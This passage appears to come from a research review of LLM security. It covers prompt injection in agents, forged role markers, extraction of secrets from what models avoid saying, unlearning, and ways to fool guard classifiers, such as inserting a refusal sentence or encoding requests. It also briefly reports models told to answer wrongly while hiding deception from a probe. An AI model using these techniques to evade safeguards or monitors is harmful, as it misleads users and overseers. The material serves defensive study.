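Ye and colleagues also tested a standard prompt injection. They hid a command in web pages that an agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarize. The command was to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates included a claim that the command came from the user.

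In 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A plain statement about who is speaking can therefore have an effect similar to that of a real tag.

Such templates might simply be more effective for some other reason. The researchers therefore fitted a model of the log-odds of success that included both Userness and the declared role:

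log-odds of success = constant + 6.01 × Userness + effect of the declared role

Among templates that declare the same role, a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness goes with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601). The probe therefore provides information that the declared role doesn't. But the researchers changed the text rather than the role signal inside the model, so some other feature of the wording could have influenced both Userness and success.

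### Position and the system role

Position also affects the internal role signal. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability of the system role was close to 100% for the first, untagged tokens and then fell steadily. It was only about 5% for the real system prompt, much the same as for the untagged text just before it.

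The probes hadn't learned this from their training data, where every role appeared at the same positions. The model itself seems to link the system role more strongly with early text than with the system tag. This would help explain why Wang and colleagues found that instructions had less authority the further they were from the start.

The role tag had more effect in behavioral tests. In *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), two gpt-oss models received a developer's policy after an instruction that conflicted with it. When the policy came in a developer message, the role that ranks just below system in these models, the models followed it in about 88% of the conflicts they resolved. When the same policy came as labeled text in a user message, they followed it in only 54 to 63%. A role can therefore matter even late in the prompt, at least in an orderly conversation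 with a developer message rather than a shuffled one with a system prompt.

Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models and found no single rule about position. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time, compared with only 23 to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages. Qwen 3 models followed a policy at the start of the conversation over later instructions in 6 to 17% of conflicts, Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42%, and the gpt-oss models in 63% and 76%. The gpt-oss figures fall to 35% and 51% if they include replies in which the model took neither action.

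Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model favored the start of the prompt, while Qwen 3 usually favors the later message. Because models can use position as a cue in opposite ways, an attacker can't assume that the same placement will work on every model, and putting a system prompt first doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, isolated the effect of the system role by subtraction:

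system authority = (share won by an instruction in the system prompt) − (share won by the same instruction when it comes first in a user message that contains both)

In the Gemma 4 family, the result was −0.03 for the smallest model, 0.19 for a larger one and 0.45 for the 31-billion-parameter version. This suggests that the system role may matter more in larger models, but three models from one family can't establish a general trend. Two Llama models scored −0.29 and −0.26, so moving an instruction into the system prompt made them less likely to follow it. The conflicts tested were about format, wording and style, not safety.

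### Newer models and forged markers

Chat software can mark roles reliably with the template's reserved tokens, because it splits any typed imitation into ordinary tokens. A model could identify the source of any text by finding the last genuine marker before it and reading the role name that follows the marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) proves that even a two-layer transformer can do this for prompts up to a fixed length.

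Yet newer commercial models still accept imitations of a conversation with a user. Edelman and colleagues planted such imitations in tool outputs, copying both the markers and the style. Models may refuse a harmful task whoever requests it, so the researchers also measured how often each model performed the task when the real user asked.

| Model | Ratio of planted text to user | Task done when planted text asked | Task done when the user asked |
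|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

A ratio near 100% means the planted text had about as much authority as the user. Claude Opus 5's ratio is slightly above 100%, but the difference is within the margin of error. These tests let the attacker insert any characters, while some real tools would block or alter some of them. With more restrictive formats, the ratio was still 83 to 87% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 5.

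Models differ in which cue misleads them. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet came from a tool, using either misleading content without false markers or random web text with false markers. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false markers did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by false markers. Style therefore doesn't dominate in every model, although it did in the four that Ye and colleagues probed.

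A small experiment by Edelman and colleagues suggests how training could make a model rely less on content and more on role markers. They trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations, and it initially identified roles from content. After they trained it to resist misleading content, it used the markers instead, but it didn't distinguish real markers from imitations. The training data contained no false markers, so trusting anything that resembled a marker gave the same right answers as trusting only real ones.

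The same problem appeared in Qwen3.5-27B. Training it against misleading content gave it almost no resistance to false markers, and training it against false markers gave it no resistance to misleading content. This supports Wang and colleagues' concern that developers may keep replacing one shortcut with another.

Role probes may help detect such attacks, because the software always has a record of the text's true source and can compare it with the probe's reading. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens that separated successful role imitations from harmless text almost perfectly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reported weaker results for probes modeled on those of Ye and colleagues, which were trained on single documents, with AUROC scores from 0.63 to 0.82 in a Qwen and a Gemma model. Neither kind of probe can be expected to catch an injection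 that works without imitating a trusted role.

### Identifying the source without obeying it

The hierarchy can also fail without role confusion. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B in the system prompt to answer only in English, then had the user ask for French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet its accuracy remained nearly perfect when they asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted.

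As in the replays with Claude Mythos 5, the model may have formed this judgment only when asked. Written reasoning is another source of evidence. One model noted in its reasoning that its reply must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code while describing its instructions in pseudocode.

Kariyappa and Suh found that the main cause of failure varied across three reasoning models. Sometimes the reasoning omitted the higher-ranked instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the right decision that the reply then didn't follow. Better perception of roles would address only some of these failures.

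### Building the separation into the model

In an ordinary model, a word starts with the same vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change this by rotating the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and transform each pair:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

For instance, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Whether the software rotates a token depends on where the text came from, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by writing different text.

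Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. The table shows the average success rate of injections planted in data.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar format | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar format | 45% | 36% |

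To check that the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers gave injected text the unrotated vectors used for instructions. The model then obeyed the injections almost twice as often. An older method, which adds a learned vector to data tokens, had little effect on average in these tests. With either method, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but with the older method, the separation fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model.

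Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, go further and put each role in its own stream of tokens, with its own position count. The model reads all the streams in parallel. On the StruQ test with a familiar format, this reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 42% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% in Qwen3-4B. It hardly helped on Gandalf, where attackers try to extract a secret and still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

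Both methods reduce injections without any training on attacks, which is good evidence that a clearer role signal helps. But the models are small, and Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Edelman and colleagues also point out that several architectural defenses, including separate streams and the position gap, weren't tested against forged markers.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model that processes trusted and untrusted text together can guarantee perfect protection. Part of their argument concerns the lowest possible error when guessing the source of a vector, if both sources are equally likely:

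lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if vectors from the two sources have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time.

In an ordinary model, the initial vectors for the two roles necessarily overlap, because the word "the" has the same vector in both. Pant and colleagues have to assume that the overlap continues in later layers. The two-layer construction by Edelman and colleagues shows that when the markers are genuine, context can reveal the source exactly, so overlap in the initial vectors doesn't make role confusion inevitable.

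Perfect separation doesn't ensure safe behavior either. The rotated vectors revealed the source from the first layer on, but more than a quarter of the injections in one StruQ test still succeeded. The argument by Pant and colleagues doesn't apply to systems in which a separate program decides whether a tool may run. In those systems, an injected command could still mislead the model, but the tool would run only if the program allowed it.

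## Withholding a word, a secret or a piece of knowledge

A model that correctly identifies who is speaking may still say something it was told to leave out. Developers use system prompts to forbid models from mentioning competitors' names, confidential figures and passwords, and each ban has to name or describe what it forbids. This puts the forbidden content in the prompt, where every later token can attend to it. The model also needs that content to comply, because it can't avoid a word without representing it.

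The instruction "Do not say X" can apply to any X, so a model can follow it without judging the consequences of saying X. A content-agnostic mechanism would be a natural way to do this. Avoiding everything that hints at X is harder, because the model has to understand what X means.

### Heads that hold back a word

A model could withhold a word through copy suppression, in which attention heads find the word in the text and lower its probability as the next token. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example, a single head in the language model GPT-2 Small.

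Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Forbidden Facts*, 2023) looked for the components of Llama-2-7B-Chat that withhold a forbidden word. They told the model to answer truthfully in one word without using the forbidden word, then had it complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". In some prompts they forbade the right answer, "California", and in others a wrong one, such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

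The model's next word depends on the sum of 1,057 contributions to the residual stream at the last token: the token's initial vector and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. The researchers patched contributions from prompts that forbade the right answer into matching prompts that forbade a wrong one, and measured

effect = (log-odds of the right answer with the patch) − (log-odds without it)

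The most influential head cut the odds by a factor of only about 2.3 on its own. Patching the top 35 contributions together, from 28 heads and seven MLPs, reproduced the full suppression. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, 36 and 34 contributions were enough. These figures count only direct effects on the output, so they leave out any earlier components that determine what these ones suppress.

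The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. They also tended to lower the probability of whatever token they attended to. To test whether the top head's attention depended on the particular word, the researchers combined its query from a prompt that forbade the right answer with the keys from a prompt that forbade a different word. The head still attended to the forbidden word, and the strength of its attention closely tracked the original. Scrambling the word's position also made little difference. This head's attention is therefore content-agnostic, meaning that it goes to the forbidden word whatever that word is.

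The mechanism as a whole is more complicated. The twelfth-ranked head gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention. The suppressing heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so they seem to respond partly to what the model is about to say. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain the attention of even one head.

### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

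Bans fail more often when the model would otherwise be very likely to use the word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France. For each prompt, P is the probability that the model gives the expected word when nothing forbids it. Rana then forbade the word, sampled 16 answers per prompt, and fitted a curve to the results:

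probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If P is 0.2, the expression in brackets is about −2.40, which gives a violation probability of 8%. If P is 0.9, it is about −0.47, which gives 39%. The curve describes averages, and prompts with the same P vary widely.

To find out why some bans fail, Rana compared prompts with similar values of P. When P was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, which is a prompt for which the model's top choice still contains the word.

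Some bans made the banned word more likely. The ban failed on 62 of the 1,004 prompts with P below 0.2, and on those it raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. An unlikely word usually has to gain probability to become the top choice, so the size of this increase is not very informative, though Rana argues that the definition of failure doesn't explain it. The existence of these cases is more informative, because they show that naming a word can lead a model to say something it otherwise rarely would.

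Attention measurements don't support the explanation that bans fail because the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "Do not". When P was high, the word received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, while "Do not" received 0.6% in both. The word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the paper omitted the figure for successes, which made the 90% look like an explanation. These measurements average over all the heads in each layer, so they could miss a difference in a few heads like those in Llama-2.

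Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In the final layer, when P was high, the MLP raised the word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

Rana also patched activations from the prompt without the ban into the last token of the prompt with it, one layer at a time. Patching after the final layer reproduces the answer without the ban, so the results from earlier layers are more informative. When the model obeyed the ban, patching had little effect until the last two layers, which suggests that the model completes the suppression there. When it failed, patching several layers earlier lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely. Patching the attention output alone had smaller effects. The outcome therefore seems to depend less on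 how much attention the ban receives than on how the late layers process it.

### White bears

In a well-known psychology experiment, people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. Mann and colleagues looked for a similar rebound in nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. They forbade a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability as the next token:

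rebound = log₂(probability after this much text) − average log₂(probability after the longest texts)

A rebound of 2 means the word is four times as likely as it is after the longest texts. Most of the models showed a rebound, and it was strongest when the added text was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

This measure doesn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. A recently mentioned word is often more likely to appear again, whether or not it was forbidden. The neutral prompts don't solve this problem, because they omit the whole instruction and apparently the word with it. A prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it would be a better control.

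Mann and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest of these were in layers 12 to 17, while the heads that suppressed the word most strongly were in layers 8 to 13.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared forbidding a concept with asking for it. They trained probes for 17 concepts and applied them to matched prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment with no further instruction, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer with the largest effect, probes applied to the tokens associated with the concept gave average scores of 0.07 when it was absent, 0.88 when forbidden and 0.87 when requested. Overall, forbidden concepts were somewhat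 less detectable than requested ones but far more detectable than absent ones.

The high scores are unsurprising when the prompt contains the forbidden word, but scores also rose in Llama and two other models when the prompt only described the forbidden concept. At the last token of the prompt, the signal for a forbidden concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while the signal for a requested concept stayed high.

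The forbidden words never appeared in the replies the researchers checked. The replies were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that didn't mention it, but only by 0.012 on a similarity scale. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that suppressed concepts persist, but they don't claim that suppression makes them stronger than asking for them would. Their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the persistent signal helps the model comply.

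Models can also change how strongly they represent a concept internally when the reply has nothing to do with it. Researchers asked 14 open models, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, to copy out an unrelated sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a given word. Every model represented the word's concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. With the "don't think" instruction, the concept's strength was near that of unrelated concepts, and often slightly higher. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative way produced a much smaller difference.

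Model size made no clear difference. The researchers therefore suspect a simple mechanism: the instruction tags text as more or less worth attending to, without the model monitoring its own thoughts. This mechanism would be content-agnostic, but they haven't yet tested it by intervening on attention.

### A secret's theme

A model told not to mention a word can leave it out and still write about the thing it names. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but when it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and its bow.

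The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a separate test, the model tried to name the secret in up to 20 guesses.

| Model | Right story chosen, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story chosen, writer told to avoid all associations | Word named, writer told not to reveal it |
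|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, because consistently choosing the wrong story also requires information about the secret. This is correct in principle, but the roughly 420 trials per model reuse stories about only 15 words, so one unusual story can affect many trials. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% with two other word lists, which makes chance a less likely explanation for its result, but the evidence for Gemini is weaker.

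When told to avoid all associations with the secret, most of the models wrote stories that pointed away from it instead of neutral ones. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in a car. A reader who expects this can choose the story that fits the word worse, which changes GPT-5.4's result from 8.8% to 91.2%. The instruction still made the secret much harder to name, with correct guesses falling from 45 to 2 out of 210.

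Some of the leakage depended on which word the model was focusing on. When Holtzman and West told Llama 4 to concentrate on a decoy word, readers identified the real secret only 51% of the time but the decoy 71% of the time. They suggest that attention drives the leakage, though they didn't examine the models' internals. The decoy didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6 hide the secret.

Leakage also depends on the task. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models often told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage in their stories, while readers chose the right story 84% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter version. This is compatible with the lack of a size trend in the thinking experiment, because a small model may represent a secret as strongly as a large one does but write stories that vary too little to reveal it.

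### The number that is missing

Avoiding a secret can also reveal it when the secret has no theme. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number to keep confidential. The models refused every direct request for it. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length, and trained decoders to infer the secret from the replies.

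With two-digit secrets, the best decoder recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it succeeded 82% of the time on Opus and 44% on Gemini. With eight digits, it identified 41% of individual digits on Gemini, where guessing would identify 10%. These are the best results across many prompts and decoders, so they show what a well-prepared attacker could achieve rather than how much an ordinary reply reveals.

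Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leakage to the models' avoidance of the protected number. For an N-digit secret, they define

suppression = 1 − (share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the secret) / 10^(−N)

A score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance would predict, and 1 means it never appears. Suppose a model lists 1,000 two-digit numbers and, apart from the secret, chooses them evenly. Every other number should appear about ten times, and the probability that a particular one is missing is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A missing number is therefore very likely to be the secret. With four digits, most numbers would be missing from such a list anyway, so an attacker needs more output or a subtler pattern. Real models don't choose numbers evenly, so the researchers had to train decoders on each model's habits.

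Several results support this explanation. When the prompt contained other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the protected one. Suppression and leakage had a correlation of 0.95 across the eight models, though mostly because the models that leaked little also suppressed little. The decoder did no better than guessing when Claude Opus 4.6 had a brief confidentiality instruction, but identified 64% of digits when the model had the most detailed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely however the instruction was worded.

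GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted best. The paper reports no leakage from either for secrets of four or more digits, although the decoder identified one-digit secrets 37% of the time on GPT-5.4 nano and 99% on Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok may still leak part of longer secrets, because the paper also reports that decoders identified the first of eight digits more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano. When the two models do resist, it seems to be because they barely avoid the secret number, so their replies hardly depend on it.

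The same approach works to some extent on personal information. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a particular fact about a user in its context while the model worked on routine tasks. Its rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a model that looked for explicit mentions. The test covered only one user's profile.

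### Unlearning through attention

Developers may also want a model to withhold something it learned in training. Unlearning methods change the weights for this purpose, and some of them work through attention.

*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to attend less to the words that carry a fact. The method multiplies the attention weight of each such word by 1 − λ, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If a word has 60% of the attention and λ is 0.5, its share falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or 43%. Small modules added to the model then learn to reproduce the new attention pattern.

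After this training, Llama-2-7B rarely reproduced the chosen facts about fictional authors but still answered questions about other authors. When asked where one author was born, it replied, "Nobody knows." Tan and colleagues describe the result as suppression of behavior rather than complete erasure. They warn that traces of the facts may remain in the model and that retraining on the same facts can bring them back.

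Another approach changes the value vectors, which are what an attention head copies from each token, and leaves the attention weights alone. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) does this in models that process both images and text. It trains the value vectors toward zero on questions about information the model should forget, and keeps them close to their original values on other questions. A second part of the training directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers.

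In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about information the model was meant to forget fell from 69.7% to 20.1% when the model also saw a picture of the person. Accuracy on information it was meant to keep fell from 43.8% to 39.2%. The best of four other methods reduced accuracy on the information to be forgotten only to 36.6%.

The method needs both the suppression of value vectors and the penalty on unwanted answers. Accuracy on the forgotten information was still 64.4% without the penalty and 57.4% without the suppression.

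The main comparison doesn't show that changing values works better than changing attention weights, because none of its four methods redirects attention. Goh and colleagues also tried suppressing the key vectors, which help determine where attention goes. This reduced recall too, but it did more damage to other knowledge.

Suppressing an attention head's values changes the content the head passes along, while redirecting its attention changes only how much of that content gets through. But neither method necessarily removes the stored fact, which may also be in the MLPs. Goh and colleagues don't assume that the model stores the information only in the values, and they leave it to future work to run stronger tests of whether someone could recover it.

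### What an adversary gains

The most generic steps in suppression are finding whatever word the prompt forbids and lowering its probability. An adversary can use these steps to suppress a word that nobody has forbidden. Wang and colleagues found that a small, innocuous addition to the prompt could make Llama-2 suppress a correct answer, whose probability fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, leaving a wrong answer as the most likely. Restoring the normal output of the top suppressing head made the correct answer the most likely again, but its probability rose to only 37.3%. The attack needs only text, but the researchers designed it after studying the model's internals.

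An adversary can also exploit avoidance to learn a secret. A filter that searches replies for the secret can't stop this, because the replies don't contain it. But to learn a numeric secret this way, the adversary must know which model is in use and how long the secret is, practice on the same model, and then collect replies written with the real secret in the prompt. The prompt must also identify the protected value, since a general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid.

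For secrets with few possible values, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to produce the protected value as often as any other. They don't know how to extend this to secrets in ordinary language, where nobody can list the alternatives. When the task allows it, keeping the secret out of the prompt avoids the problem.

An adversary with access to a model's activations could use a probe to look for a forbidden concept directly, and one with access to the weights could retrain the model to recover unlearned facts. A developer can monitor a model with the same kind of probe. To test whether a model could hide from such a probe on instruction, researchers told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to answer some questions wrongly on purpose while suppressing any internal sign of deception. The models kept giving wrong answers, but telling them to hide the deception didn't lower the deception probe's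 scores.

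## Whether separate safety classifiers judge content

Developers often check a model with a second one, called a guard model, which classifies a prompt, a reply or both as safe or unsafe. Because the guard doesn't have to answer the request, an agreeable opening can't draw it into continuing a harmful reply. But the guard is also trained on labeled examples, and it can learn shortcuts from them.

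### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Developers training a guard to judge replies need examples of both safe and harmful replies to harmful requests. They often get the safe ones from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without it. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two widely used training sets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard could do well on such data by treating the wording of a refusal as proof of safety.

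To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted a one-sentence refusal into harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals on each reply and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they inserted three sentences that weren't refusals, such as a fact about geography. The table shows failures as a share of 282 harmful replies.

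| Guard | Control sentence at the start | Refusal at the start | Refusal in the middle | Refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.7% | 37.7% | 18.9% | 19.6% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 5.0% | 21.7% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 5.7% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4.6% | 18.1% | 8.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.3% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 5.0% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 16.7% |
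| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.9% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught only 67.4% of the harmful replies, so a refusal at the start reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second test set, a refusal at the end caused failures on 59.4% of harmful replies. The larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models did much better, and with a refusal at the start, their failure rates were only about two points above the control. The controls covered only the start, so it's less clear how much of the effect at other positions comes from refusal wording.

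WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, and the GuardReasoner models on GR-Train. Two other guards were trained on Aegis2, to which its developers added 5,200 safe replies that also explain harms or redirect the conversation. Those two guards failed 5.6% and 4.9% of the time, close to their control rates of 5.3% and 3.6%. This suggests that the training data causes the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways.

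The shortcut depends on more than isolated words. A bare statement of inability changed WildGuard's verdict on 4.6% of harmful replies, while a complete refusal changed it on 21.4% and a complete refusal with an apology on 37.7%. WildGuard therefore seems to respond to how fully a sentence expresses refusal. This is a kind of meaning, but it concerns the speaker's attitude rather than the reply's consequences.

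To find the components responsible for the mistakes, Feng and colleagues kept each guard's weights fixed and trained an on/off switch for every attention head and MLP neuron, so that one set of components reproduced the correct verdicts and the rest reproduced the mistakes. Permanently disabling the second set, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of components, cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% when the refusal was at the start of the reply. The rate also fell from 12.2% to 2.8% when the refusal was at the end, even though the switches had been trained only on refusals at the start. The guards still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before.

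Part of the improvement may come from guards flagging more replies of every kind. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of harmful replies, up from 64%, but its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) fell from about 70% to 56%, as inferred from the reported scores. WildGuard's precision fell less, from about 87% to 81%, while its failures at the start dropped to 2.9%.

These figures come from running the guards on edited text. A real attacker would have to get the chat model to write both the refusal and the harmful content.

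### Unread and unenforced content

A guard may let a harmful request through because it failed to interpret the request, or because it interpreted the request correctly and still returned "safe". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced*, point out that an attack success rate combines these two failures, which need different repairs. If the content is unread, more training on verdicts won't help, because the guard lacks the information it needs for a better verdict. It has to learn to read the text, or another program has to decode it first. Training on verdicts may be enough if the guard reads the content but fails to act on it.

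To separate the failures, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings. They trained a probe on each guard's activations for the plain requests, then applied it to the encoded ones without retraining. If the probe still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations apparently still carried some of the content. They then compared the probe's outputs with the guard's verdicts.

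An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe worked on most encodings. Stricter checks removed most of these results.

| Checks applied | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Control for the length of the request | 6 | 7 |
| Score clearly above that for encodings the base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
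| Probe tested only on requests it hadn't seen in plain text | 3 | 4 |

Length mattered because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, a difference that remains after encoding. The last check mattered because a probe can identify a request from its training data without detecting harm. This check lowered the highest AUROC from 0.985 to 0.845. Before these checks, Llama Guard seemed to have decoded 77 of 100 harmful requests written in a simple cipher, but it blocked none of them. Its base model couldn't decode any of these requests, so the probe was probably responding to surface features.

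WildGuard blocked only 25 of 100 harmful requests in one encoding, but 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests labeled as encoded. Its blocks in that encoding therefore don't show that it detected the harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the result. With no encoding or label, Llama Guard blocked 23 of 100 harmless requests and WildGuard blocked 45. The harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so both guards seem to rely partly on topic.

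The clearest evidence that safety classifiers can detect harmful content internally without blocking it came from text with invisible characters inserted. Zhang and colleagues counted about 8 such cases per 100 harmful requests for Llama Guard and about 7 for WildGuard. A probe trained on those requests would have given counts of 17 and 23.

Even the lower figures may be too high. A request counts as read if its probe score is higher than those of three-quarters of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a quarter of requests would pass by chance. That would be about 4 of the 17 harmful requests that Llama Guard let through and about 7 of the 29 that WildGuard let through. WildGuard's result is no higher than chance, and Llama Guard's is only somewhat higher.

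The experiment doesn't show how often a guard fails to represent a request's content. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 requests in any true cipher, but Zhang and colleagues classify these cases as unmeasured, because a guard might represent the content in a form that a simple probe can't detect. They also didn't test whether the information the probe found could have influenced the verdict. Knowing whether a guard failed to represent the content or failed to use it would help in choosing a repair, but these rates are too uncertain to show which failure is more common.

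### Surface features in probe-based classifiers

The same warning applies when the probe itself is the classifier. Wang and colleagues, whose harmfulness probes had learned the phrasing of requests, also tried a simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases. It was usually more than 95% accurate, nearly as good as the probes. The probes often failed on new datasets. One for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on data like its training set but caught only 29% of harmful requests from another benchmark. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. The detector that Yin and colleagues built from surviving harm signals has the same problem.

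Many benchmarks contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this by training probes on all but one of a collection of datasets and testing them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under the usual test to 0.912. To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight with and without each dataset:

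retention = lowest value of (weight without the dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.1, which suggests that the feature mainly identifies that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, didn't close the gap.

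A probe that reads a model's activations detects malicious prompts somewhat better if the model is first asked to classify the prompt, and it improves about as much when the labels don't refer to harm. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to label each prompt "malicious" or "benign", which raised the probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, while the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6. The meaningful labels had an advantage when the probe was allowed very few false alarms. The probe learns what counts as malicious from its own training examples, so this result doesn't show that it ignores content, but David and Fomin don't claim that it detects harmfulness itself.

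### Classifiers in production

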